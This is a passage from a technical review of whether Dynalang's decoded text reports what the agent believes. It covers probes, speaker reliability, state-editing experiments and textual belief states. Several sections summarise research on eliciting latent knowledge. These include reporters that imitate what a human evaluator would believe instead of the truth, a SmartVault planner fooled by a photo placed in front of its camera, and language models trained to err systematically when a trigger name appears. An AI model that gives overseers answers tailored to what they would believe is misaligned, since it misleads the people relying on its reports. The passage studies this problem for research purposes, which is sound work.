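A token loss could help Dynalang in a similar way, because a bottle may take up few pixels, but its name counts as much in that loss as any other word. No experiment described here tests whether this improves the information that the latent state retains about the bottle itself.

### How strong is Dynalang's own evidence?

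The main illustration of Dynalang's states is the pair of imagined rollouts described earlier, in which either the papers or the bottle is on the living-room table. Both are consistent with the text. Lin and colleagues accurately describe the rollouts as qualitative evidence.

Two rollouts can show that the model gives both outcomes some probability, but they are weak evidence of how much. If the model put the papers on the table half the time and the bottle the other half, two random samples would show one of each 50% of the time. If it put the papers there only 10% of the time and the bottle otherwise, two samples would still show one of each 18% of the time. These rollouts were also chosen for display, which makes them even weaker evidence than two random samples.

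The illustration also lacks a control. HomeGrid places objects at random, so a model that ignored the sentence would sometimes predict a bottle on that table too. Rollouts from the same moment with a different sentence, such as one that puts both objects in the kitchen, would show how much the text contributed. Lin and colleagues report no systematic probe of Dynalang's states, such as one that predicts each object's room over many episodes.

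LangRoom provides some quantitative evidence, because the agent can't reliably name the ball's colour unless its state contains the colour. The actor works like a probe behind a stop-gradient, since its errors don't change the world model. But the world model also trains on the correct answers. In this respect, Dynalang is more like the agent that Das and colleagues trained on the questions than like SimCore. The agent can also stay near the ball until it has to answer, so a correct answer may not require remembering the colour.

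### Information the policy doesn't use

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the agent uses the information that the probe decodes. Suppose one number in the latent state, u, encodes which room a bottle is in, and another, v, encodes whether the left door is open. If the policy's preference for going left is 0 × u + 2 × v, a probe could read the bottle's room from u every time, but changing u would not affect that preference.

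The exploring agents are probably a real example of this. Visiting a red chair earns the same point as visiting a blue table, so the policy has no obvious use for shape or colour. SimCore and CPC|A both earned more reward than the plain LSTM agent, but the probe could identify shapes only from SimCore's memory. CPC|A's improvement therefore did not come from shape information that the probe could read. SimCore most likely stored shapes because it had to generate future images.

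A fact can also be easy to decode while the model's predictions about it are wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with a planner that received the exact state of CartPole but had random noise in its predictions. A probe could recover the state perfectly at every noise level, because the noise affected only the predictions, but the planner's reward fell as the noise increased.

The evidence that the Dynalang agent uses information is stronger than the evidence about how the agent stores it. Hints raised the agent's HomeGrid scores. They can reach the policy only through the latent state, so the state must contain some of their information and the policy must be using it.

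The state might encode that information as a probability for each room, which changes as the agent looks around, or just as the words "bottle" and "living room", which the policy has learned to follow. If the agent searches the living room and finds nothing, the probability for that room should fall, but the stored words could stay the same. A probe trained on states from just after the hint would succeed in both cases, because the words alone are enough to predict the room.

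## Does the decoded text say what the agent believes?

Dynalang's text forecasts can reflect what the agent has seen, but Dynalang is trained to predict what somebody will say next. A forecast therefore matches the agent's belief only when the person or program supplying the text is reliable about the subject. The text in Lin and colleagues' environments is reliable, so their results don't show what the decoded text would reflect if the supplied text were unreliable.

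### Plates on the counter

The best evidence that the decoded text reflects the agent's beliefs comes from HomeGrid, where the agent saw plates on the kitchen counter and the model then completed "the plates are in the" with "kitchen". HomeGrid has three rooms, and the opening words fit all of them, so the model probably got the room from the image. Each room has its own floor texture, which the model could connect with the room's name. Lin and colleagues suggest that the same could happen in other settings. For example, an agent that sees flames on a burner could predict that somebody will say "the stove is on".

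The text decoder uses the same latent state as the image and reward decoders. If the model predicts "kitchen" as the location of the plates, an imagined walk to the kitchen should usually show plates, and an imagined attempt to pick them up should bring a reward when the task is to get them. If words, images and rewards agreed in this way, it would be reasonable to say that the word expresses the agent's belief.

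However, one completion is weak evidence, because a model that ignored the images and picked a room at random would be right a third of the time. A better check would be to give the model the same opening words after the agent had seen the plates in the living room. LangRoom provides stronger evidence that what the agent sees affects what it says, because the agent learned to name randomly chosen colours that it could find out in time only by looking.

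### What the speaker adds

Suppose the agent has a belief about where the bottle is, and somebody starts to talk about it. An ideal forecast of the next word would be

p(word | state) = Σ_w p(word | w, speaker) · b(w).

Here w is one way the world might be, b(w) is the probability that the agent's latent state assigns to w, and p(word | w, speaker) is the probability that this speaker would use the word if w were true. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each possible world and adds the results. Dynalang has no separate parts for the belief and the speaker, so the formula describes what a well-trained forecast should equal, not how the network computes it.

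Say the bottle is in either the kitchen or the living room, and the agent is 95% sure it is in the kitchen. Somebody says "the bottle is in the". If the speaker knows where the bottle is and always tells the truth, the forecast for "kitchen" is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. If the speaker instead says "living room" 80% of the time, wherever the bottle is, the forecast for "kitchen" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2, even though the agent's belief is the same.

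The table adds two more speakers. The last column shows the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that the agent should assign to the kitchen after the speaker says "living room".

| Speaker | Forecast for "kitchen" | Belief in the kitchen after hearing "living room" |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.95 | 0 |
| Right nine times out of ten | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Says "living room" 80% of the time, whatever the facts | 0.20 | 0.95 |
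| Always wrong | 0.05 | 1 |

The agent would walk to the kitchen to find the bottle, because its policy uses the latent state, not the decoded text. A researcher who took the 0.20 for a belief would wrongly conclude that the agent expects to find the bottle in the living room. The agent would be working correctly, with good estimates of both where the bottle is and what the speaker will say.

This can happen even when speakers are careful and honest. Suppose someone leaves the bottle in the living room and goes out, and the agent then watches another person carry it to the kitchen. When the first person comes back and starts to say where the bottle is, the best forecast of their next words is "living room". To cover this case, w has to include what the speaker has seen as well as where the bottle is.

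The decoded text also depends on what people choose to mention. Most of the time nobody is talking about the bottle, so the best forecast is padding or a word about something else, whatever the agent believes about the bottle. To decode that belief, a researcher has to feed the model some opening words, which the model treats as real speech. In HomeGrid, the script can produce "i moved the bottle to the kitchen" when an object has just moved. A model that receives "i moved the bottle to the" should therefore infer that the bottle is no longer where the agent last saw it, so the prompt would change the belief the researcher wanted to read.

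### A script that is always right

HomeGrid fills in sentence templates from the actual state of the environment. Its speaker is therefore close to the one in the first row of the table, and the best forecast is close to the agent's belief. A model that learned to report where things are would produce nearly the same words as one that learned to predict the script. The plates example doesn't show which of these a model learned, and neither do HomeGrid scores, because they don't measure the decoded text.

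There is a small gap, because the script delivers one token per step while objects keep moving. In "the bottle is in the living room", the word "living" arrives five steps after the first word. Each object has a 5% chance of moving at each step, so there is about a 23% chance that the bottle has moved by then, though sometimes only within the room. An agent that saw the bottle leave the living room halfway through the sentence should still expect to hear "living".

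Another template describes objects that will appear later. The sentence "there will be bottle in the kitchen later" comes five steps before the bottle appears, so the correct completion can name a room that doesn't contain a bottle yet. Lin and colleagues don't report what the model predicts in either situation.

### Text from people who disagree

Outside a simulator, text comes from many people, and some of them are wrong. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes a writer as having beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention to communicate something, then puts it into words. A language model trains only on the words, but Andreas argues that it can still learn to infer the beliefs and goals behind a passage, because they help predict how the passage will continue.

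Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten propositions by a single author. He trained a small LSTM on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author for 98% of new articles. When Andreas set the starting state to the average state for A articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

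The network modeled each kind of author well, but the articles it generated contradicted each other. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a language model trained on conflicting authors to encode a single belief about a disputed proposition, because the beliefs belong to whichever author the model is currently imitating.

Unlike this network, Dynalang also receives images and rewards, so an estimate of the bottle's location that doesn't depend on any author would help it make predictions. To forecast words from unreliable speakers, it would also need an estimate of what each speaker thinks. Its latent state could then contain two estimates of where the bottle is, and a text decoder trained on speech would output the speaker's.

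The forecast can also change while the belief stays the same. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be the truthful one or the one who favours "living room". The forecast for "kitchen" is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.58. If an earlier remark about something else reveals who is speaking, the forecast rises to 0.95 or falls to 0.2, even though the agent has learned nothing about the bottle.

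The same language model can give quite different answers depending on whom it is imitating. Andreas cites results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions. The models are several years old, so the percentages are out of date.

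A network can keep a fact in its internal state while its text contradicts it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models given extra training to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer whatever the model wrote.

Text can still be related to what a model represents. Andreas also reviews a 2021 experiment he ran with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye on language models that process descriptions of text adventures and laboratory procedures. Linear probes recovered the state of the objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. When the researchers edited the model's representation of a beaker so that it was represented as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. The internal representation controlled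 the text in that case, and the training documents described each situation consistently.

### Reconstructed, forecast and spoken words as evidence

Dynalang's reconstructed words are the weakest evidence of what the agent believes, because the decoder is trained to repeat the words the agent receives. If the agent has just seen the bottle in the kitchen and someone says "living room", the decoder's target is still "living" and then "room".

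Forecasts are more useful because they can draw on what the agent has seen, but how closely they match what the agent believes depends on the speaker.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards that help in judging the spoken answers in LangRoom. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable. An agent that is 95% sure the bottle is in the kitchen answers honestly if it says "kitchen", even if the bottle is in the living room.

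In LangRoom, the true colour, the environment's next word and the rewarded answer are always the same. An agent that has seen the ball earns the most by naming its colour, which is both truthful and honest. But suppose the answers came from a person who calls purple balls "blue". After seeing a purple ball, the agent would earn 1 for "blue" and lose 0.1 for "purple", so training would teach it to say "blue". The term that pulls speech towards the model's forecast would also push it to say "blue", because that would be the forecast.

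Even in the original LangRoom, an honest answer doesn't show whether the agent is certain of the colour or only guessing.

### A reporter that imitates the person asking

The purple ball is a simple case of a problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions with good predicted results. It could therefore choose to put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, because the predicted image would look good even if the diamond were gone. An agent that plans with decoded images is similar and has the same weakness.

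To predict that picture correctly, the model must in some form represent that something is blocking the camera. Christiano and colleagues would therefore like to ask the model whether the diamond is still there. They imagine adding a reporter, a second output network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions. People would train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are confident of the right answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when they can't tell what happened.

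This training could produce either of two very different reporters. The direct translator looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video. When the photograph hides a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

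If people label every training example correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data can't separate them. If people mislabel 10 examples out of 1,000, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels while the direct translator disagrees with 10, so training favours the simulator.

In one respect, Dynalang's decoded text is further from an honest report than the answers of the SmartVault's reporter. Christiano and colleagues want answers about the world and worry that training might produce predictions of what humans would say instead. Dynalang is meant to predict speech. If speakers are unreliable, a direct translator would predict their speech poorly, so the losses would train the model away from direct translation.

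Friedl and colleagues put the problem into mathematical form, using causal diagrams of the agent, the environment and the evaluator that gives feedback. They use the term evaluation simulator for an agent that gives the answers its evaluator would believe. They prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in all conditions is an evaluation simulator. This is the case with the purple ball.
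- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The result holds for any training method that has no preference between agents that do equally well in training.

The second result proves that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. In practice, gradient descent also finds some solutions more easily than others. In HomeGrid, storing the bottle's room and naming it may well be simpler than modelling a separate speaker, especially since the only speaker there is a reliable script. We don't know which solution Dynalang found, because both would give the same forecasts.

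### Three ways to narrow the gap

**Truthful speakers.** The simplest solution is to train on true text. This is easy in a simulator, because a script can read the facts directly. Under the formula, the best forecast then equals the belief. This would be enough for a researcher who only wants to inspect an agent in HomeGrid.

When the training language comes from people, its accuracy also depends on whether they know the answer. Suppose the agent has looked inside a cupboard and its owner has not. The owner may honestly say that the bowls are in the cupboard when they are not, and a model trained on many such owners will learn to predict what owners think. The decoded text would be least reliable where the agent knows more than the people around it, which is also where its report would be most useful.

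A forecast that matched the agent's belief during training could also diverge from it later if new speakers arrive. The TruthfulQA prompts show how strongly the apparent source of a text can affect a model's answers.

Training can instead reward answers that someone has checked and found true. This separates the direct translator from the human simulator whenever the check reveals something an ordinary observer would miss. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to work out the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. Under these conditions, rewarding true answers is a sensible way to encourage honest ones.

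Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool another. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one, while the observer thinks of three others and finds no sign that anyone used them. The operator can label this example correctly, and a reporter that imitates the observer would get it wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would get it right, but it would still fail if the system later used a weakness that no human knows about.

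That last objection has little force for a bottle in a house, because anyone can open the door and look, and a simulator can check every answer automatically. Training on checked answers should work well for ordinary facts like this, provided it includes many cases where the agent has seen something that the person asking has not. The objection is much stronger for facts that nobody can check.

Training an agent on checked answers teaches it to be right, so the training may improve its beliefs as well as its reports. If its beliefs change, a researcher who wanted to know what the original agent believed, including its mistakes, would be studying a different agent.

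*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) suggests treating text as a sensor that gives a partial and lossy view of the world's underlying state. Such a sensor can still be useful, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is useful to someone who knows about the error. The last column of the table above shows how an agent could use text this way. It should believe the reliable speaker, give some weight to the one who is right nine times out of ten, and ignore the one whose words don't depend on the facts.

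Dynalang is well suited to learning which speakers are reliable, since it can compare what people say with what it later sees. If one speaker's sentences rarely match the rooms the agent then enters, relying on them increases the prediction loss. A model trained only on text can't make this comparison. Alaswad and colleagues point out that many different states of the world fit the same sentence, and that more text may not determine which one is real. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with unreliable speakers.

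A researcher could also use the speaker's known error rate to work backwards from the forecast. If the speaker is right nine times out of ten and q is the forecast for "kitchen", the belief is

b = (q − 0.1) / 0.8.

A forecast of 0.86 gives a belief of 0.95. The same forecast could also come from a belief of 0.86 and a speaker who is always right, so the researcher has to know which speaker the model's forecast is based on. For the speaker who says "living room" 80% of the time wherever the bottle is, the forecast is 0.2 for every belief, so the researcher can't use it to work out the belief about the bottle.

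The sensor view therefore explains how an agent can form good beliefs from bad text, but the decoded text is still a forecast of what will be said, not a report of what the agent believes. One option is to tell the model how reliable each speaker is, then ask it what a perfectly reliable speaker would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, which would learn from evaluators of varying quality and then answer as if for an ideal one. Christiano and colleagues worry about the step this relies on, where the model must generalise correctly to an evaluator it has not seen in training.

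### One sample from many

Even if an agent samples words with probabilities that match its beliefs, a single decoded word is weak evidence of what it believes. An agent that is 95% sure the kitchen is the right room produces "kitchen" in 95% of draws, only 1.9 times as often as an agent that considers the kitchen and one other room equally likely. In 100 separate draws from the same state, the first agent would usually produce "kitchen" between 91 and 99 times, which practically rules out the second.

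The draws have to start from the same point, because each sampled step in an imagined rollout limits what can follow. In the HomeGrid rollouts with the papers and the bottle, one random draw put the papers on the living-room table. Any text decoded later in that rollout should fit a world with papers on the table, even if the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.3. The text would describe that one imagined future without giving its probability.

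Something similar happens in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models produce several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in these probabilities came from which piece of reasoning preceded them.

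The same work measures how much one output reveals about a model's belief. Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that each answer reflects with some noise. They asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

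For the most capable models, one hidden number per case predicted held-out answers quite well. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary, and the models' decisions were less consistent with each other.

This is encouraging for language models that can state a probability, but Dynalang can't, because HomeGrid's sentences contain no numbers and no words such as "probably". Its uncertainty shows only across many samples, and nobody has tested whether those samples predict the agent's actions as well as a capable language model's stated probability predicts its decisions.

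### Facts without words

HomeGrid's descriptions name an object or a bin and the room it is in, but never mention tables, corners or which things are next to each other. The decoded images in the two rollouts showed whether the papers or the bottle was on the table, but no sentence in the training text could express this difference, since "the bottle is in the living room" was true in both.

The templates also can't express that something is absent. If the agent looks around the whole kitchen and finds no bottle, it can't forecast "the bottle is not in the kitchen", because the script never produces that sentence. The information could still show up as a lower probability of "kitchen" after "the bottle is in the", but a researcher who looked only at the most likely word might miss it.

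People can add sentences about tables and empty kitchens to the training text, but it is harder to know what to add when the model's representation of the world doesn't match human concepts. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. In a mild case, the predictor stores what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "out of the country". A translator can go through the points, find the diamond and pick the matching description.

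In the worst case, the most accurate model has no parts that correspond to familiar objects, and it isn't clear how anyone would label its states. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent and the people questioning it share the same set of variables. That seems safe for bottles and rooms, but less so for Christiano and colleagues' example of a robbery that exploits an unknown property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. People who don't know about that property never write about it, so a decoder trained on their text would have no words for it, even if the model's predictions of the video depended on it.

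## How could the match between text and belief be tested or enforced?

A researcher could test the match in a simulator, which records where every object is, or enforce it by building an agent whose memory consists of text. Lin and colleagues report no systematic test of this kind for Dynalang, so the four tests below are proposals.

The test uses a simplified HomeGrid with three rooms, a table in each, and a bottle on one of the tables. To read the text, the researcher pauses the agent, copies its latent state, feeds the copy the words "the bottle is in the", and samples the next token 500 times. The agent itself never receives these words, so they can't change what it does.

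### Comparing words with pictures and rewards

Suppose the bottle stays in one place during each episode, and is on the kitchen table in 60% of episodes, on the living-room table in 30% and on the dining-room table in 10%. An agent that has found the living-room table empty should give the kitchen table a probability of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

The researcher samples the next word, then runs 500 imagined walks to the kitchen table from the same copy. Each walk ends in an attempt to pick up the bottle. The share of walks in which the decoded image shows a bottle gives a second estimate of the model's probability. If the task is "get the bottle", the average predicted reward gives a third.

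| Text forecast for "kitchen" | Images and rewards | Actual share of episodes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | The text matches a correct belief |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 | The text matches a belief that ignores the empty table |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | The text does not match the belief |

The researcher has to group the episodes by what the agent has seen, because a model that always gave the kitchen a probability of 0.60 would look perfectly calibrated across the full set of episodes.

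Predicted rewards need checking against the images. In *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, DreamerV3 predicted rewards 50 times higher than the real ones in a maze where rewards were rare. Imagined rollouts can also go wrong even when the model's state contains the right information, so short rollouts are safer than long ones. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three copies of LeWorldModel on a simulated running robot. A decoder could recover the real effects of an intervention from the models' states, but the effects they imagined five steps later were less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

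### Moving the bottle while the agent is away

Now suppose that at each step the bottle has a 5% chance of jumping to a random table, possibly the one it is already on. A sentence tells the agent that the bottle is in the kitchen. With no further information, the correct probability that it is still there falls to 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.95^14, or about 0.66, after 14 steps. The agent then reaches the kitchen and finds the table empty, so the probability drops to 0. Ten steps after the agent leaves, the probability has risen to about 0.13, because the bottle may have returned.

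The researcher reads the text just before the agent sees the table, just afterwards and ten steps later, and records which room the agent enters next. If the forecast for "kitchen" drops sharply just as the agent turns towards another room, that is evidence that the text matches the agent's belief. If the agent leaves while the forecast for "kitchen" is still high, the text is probably repeating the hint. The text can also change while the agent keeps searching the kitchen.

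An agent could learn to leave any room with an empty table, without representing where else the bottle might be. In half of the episodes, the researcher should therefore show the agent an empty living-room table just before it enters the kitchen. The text should then favour "dining", and the agent should go to the dining room.

### Adding a speaker who is often wrong

HomeGrid's script is reliable, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent's text forecasts speech or reports belief. The researcher therefore trains a new agent with two speakers and puts the speaker's name before each sentence. Ann always names the room where the bottle is. Bob says "living room" 80% of the time and each of the other rooms 10% of the time, regardless of where the bottle is.

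The agent has just seen the bottle in the kitchen. If the prompt names Ann as the speaker, a good forecast gives "kitchen" a probability close to 1, and if it names Bob, 0.1. If the prompt names nobody and the two speak equally often, the forecast should be about 0.55. The agent should return to the kitchen in all three cases. This would show that the text depends on the speaker while the agent's behaviour depends on what it saw.

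It would still leave open whether Ann's name makes the text a report of the belief. To test this, the researcher could remove all of Ann's sentences about plates from the training data and keep Bob's. After the agent has seen the plates in the kitchen, the researcher prompts the model with Ann's name. If the forecast is "kitchen", the model has combined what the agent saw with Ann's reliability. If the forecast is "living", the model has probably learned how people talk about plates, and the text does not match the belief.

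### Editing the state

Even if the probabilities match, the words and the actions may depend on different parts of the latent state. To test this, the researcher collects states in which the camera shows the same bare wall and the task is "get the bottle", then sorts them by whether the text favours "kitchen" or "living". Subtracting the average memory in the "kitchen" group from the average memory in the "living" group gives a direction d. The edit is

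h′ = h + α d,

where α sets the strength. The researcher edits h_t because the encoder replaces z_t at the next step.

Suppose the agent normally walks to the kitchen in 90 of 100 such episodes. If the edit changes the text to "living" and the agent now walks to the living room in 85 of them, the text and the actions share information about the bottle. If the text changes but the agent still walks to the kitchen in 90 episodes, the edit has changed something that the policy does not use.

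A random edit of the same size should change neither the words nor the route. When the task is "get the plates", the bottle edit should not change the route either. The researcher could also find d by following the gradient of the text decoder. But because the memory has 4,096 entries, this can produce an edit that changes the word but resembles nothing the agent encounters in play. If the action then stayed the same, that would be weak evidence against a match.

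### Editing a board in Othello

In the best-known experiment of this type, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello. They trained it on 20 million random games, written as lists of squares, and never gave it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was only 0.02% when they left out all training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

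A nonlinear probe could classify a square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed a changed disc, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a simpler way to make the same edit. The network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so adding a single vector at each layer can change its owner. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the original method and 0.10 with the added vector. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), seven language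 models trained on the game also learned the board layout.

These edits show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves. But the network has no goal and receives no reward, so they don't show whether a similar edit would change what an agent chooses to do. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. It may use a shortcut in these positions, although edits to the board representation still worked there. An agent could have a similar shortcut from a hint to an action, so one failed edit would not prove that it ignores its belief.

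### Edits to agents and world models

Some later experiments measure only whether an edit has an effect. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the hidden states of IRIS, a transformer world model, along directions that probes had found for the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout. The size of the shift correlated with the size of the change in the model's predictions at 0.96 or higher. This is weak evidence that the model uses those directions to represent position, because Zhang did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. A large enough shift in many other directions would also change the predictions.

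*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) used a stricter standard. It replaced a transformer's representation of one agent's belief with the representation from another sequence, then compared the new predictions with the answer from Bayes' rule. Mixing the two representations gave intermediate predictions. The same check would improve the HomeGrid edit, since applying half the shift should produce intermediate probabilities for the words, the images and the choice of room.

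An edit also has to last long enough to affect a walk. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edited DreamerV3 and two other world models once, then let them run without further changes. In DreamerV3, the edit changed the probabilities of the prior code. Later resetting z_t to its unedited value left most of the effect in place, but resetting h_t removed it. This supports editing the memory, h_t, in HomeGrid.

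Yao and colleagues also tried ten methods that learn from training examples which edit to make. Across 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on new test episodes than on validation episodes, and 25 helped in validation but did harm in testing. A direction that works in the HomeGrid episodes used to find it could therefore fail in others.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, changed an object's velocity in a small recurrent model of two colliding objects by editing its 192-number state along four directions. A single edit redirected the next 12 predicted steps. Edits to position failed the controls for specificity, so a test about where a bottle is may have the same problem.

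*Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), by the same researchers, followed the velocity edit through the model. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of the change's squared length lay along the original four directions, but the edit still steered the rollout. A researcher who looked for the edited belief in those directions a step later might wrongly conclude that it had vanished.

Other experiments tested how editing an agent's internals affects its behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that normally took a short route through a box-pushing puzzle. After researchers edited its internal plan, it planned and took a longer route. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) identified small circuits that control how DreamerV3 acts on its memory. Using these circuits to edit the model changed its behaviour as intended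 90% of the time on average. These edits changed the model rather than one belief at one moment, but they show that researchers can find the parts of a Dreamer agent that connect memory to action.

Results for language models have been weaker. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), editing a model's belief about its opponent moved its strategy in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of one type of game, but the effects were limited. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict fairly well how committed a model was to its next action, but edits at the same place produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits. The study had no edit known to work on this model, so the failure may lie in its method.

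None of these experiments edited an agent like Dynalang along a direction that changes its words.

### Making text the only memory

Instead of testing a text decoder after training, a designer can make the text itself the state. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, do this with a language model that works in three stages:

- **Encode:** ŝ_t ~ p(ŝ_t | history)
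- **Predict:** ŝ_{t+1} ~ p(ŝ_{t+1} | ŝ_t, a_t)
- **Decode:** ô_{t+1} ~ p(ô_{t+1} | ŝ_{t+1}, a_t)

Here ŝ is a list of facts in text, such as "the banana is on the table", a is an action and ô is the predicted observation. After the first stage, the model has no access to the history, a restriction Gao and colleagues call strict mediation. A "leaky" model also produces a state but can still use the history when it predicts.

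Dynalang's predictions already pass through its numeric latent state, as strict mediation requires, because its decoders and prior receive only that state and the action. Strict mediation alone does not make the state readable to a person.

In their main theoretical result, Gao and colleagues argue that if a strictly mediated model predicts the next observation perfectly for every history and action, its state must contain everything in the history that helps with that prediction. If the model produced the same text after seeing a bottle in the kitchen and after seeing one in the living room, it could not correctly predict what the agent would find in the kitchen in both cases. A leaky model could, even if its state were always the word "hello", because it can look up the bottle in the history. Gao and colleagues use "identifiability" to mean that, under strict mediation, prediction accuracy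 is evidence of the state's quality.

The result requires a stronger assumption than predictions being accurate on average. Suppose an agent that has seen nothing believes a bottle is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the living room, and the encoder samples "bottle in kitchen" and "bottle in living room" each half the time. For an agent that has seen the bottle in the kitchen, the encoder always produces "bottle in kitchen". Averaged over samples, the predictions are perfect for both agents. But the text "bottle in kitchen" doesn't show whether the agent is certain or guessing, so it has lost information from the history.

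The conclusion holds if the prediction is right for each text that the encoder produces, not just on average. Gao and colleagues use this stricter condition in a second result that covers imperfect models:

I(o_{t+1}; history | ŝ_t, a_t) ≤ ε

The left side is the information about the next observation that is in the history but not in the state. The right side, ε, is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and those predicted from each sampled state. If ε is 0.1 nats, the state is missing at most 0.1 nats of that information. Both results cover only the next observation. Predictions further ahead also depend on how accurately the model updates its state.

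### Results in text games

Ordinary gradients can't pass through text, just as they can't pass through Dynalang's codes, so Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning. For each example, the model samples four states, four next states from each state, and four observations from each next state, giving 64 predictions. Training then raises the probability of the texts that led to better predictions.

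The researchers tested the method on cooking games in TextWorld and science tasks in ScienceWorld. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of stated facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that are stated. If there are five facts to find and a model states four, three of them correct, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. The table shows results for the most complex observations, except in the last row, which gives results for predictions nine steps ahead.

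| Test | Observation F1, leaky | Observation F1, strict | State F1, leaky | State F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 32 billion parameters | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
| TextWorld, 4 billion, nine steps ahead | 0.433 | 0.570 | 0.106 | 0.210 |

The first row is the clearest evidence for the theory, because both models predicted observations about equally well but the strict model had the more accurate state. The 98% improvement in rollouts that Gao and colleagues report comes from the last row, but a score of 0.210 is still low.

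The state score is also a poor test of whether the state tracks hidden objects, because it compares the state with the facts needed to describe the next observation. If the state correctly included a bottle in another room, the bottle would count as an unnecessary fact and lower the score. Gao and colleagues did not train an agent to act on these states. Giving a policy only the text would force its actions to depend on the text, but nobody yet knows whether such a policy could act well.

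### Visual detail and private codes

In these games the observations are already text, so a textual state loses little information. HomeGrid would also be fairly easy to describe in text, since a short list can give the position of every object. In a scanned home, a list of ordinary facts would leave out most textures, shapes and exact distances, some of which an agent needs to get through a doorway.

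Text can carry as much information as a Dynalang code, which holds at most 160 bits, because 50 tokens from Dynalang's vocabulary could hold about 750. But a model that had to reconstruct images from those 50 tokens would reduce its loss by using words as arbitrary symbols for patterns of pixels. The pressure to abandon the words' normal meanings would increase with the amount of visual detail the text had to carry.

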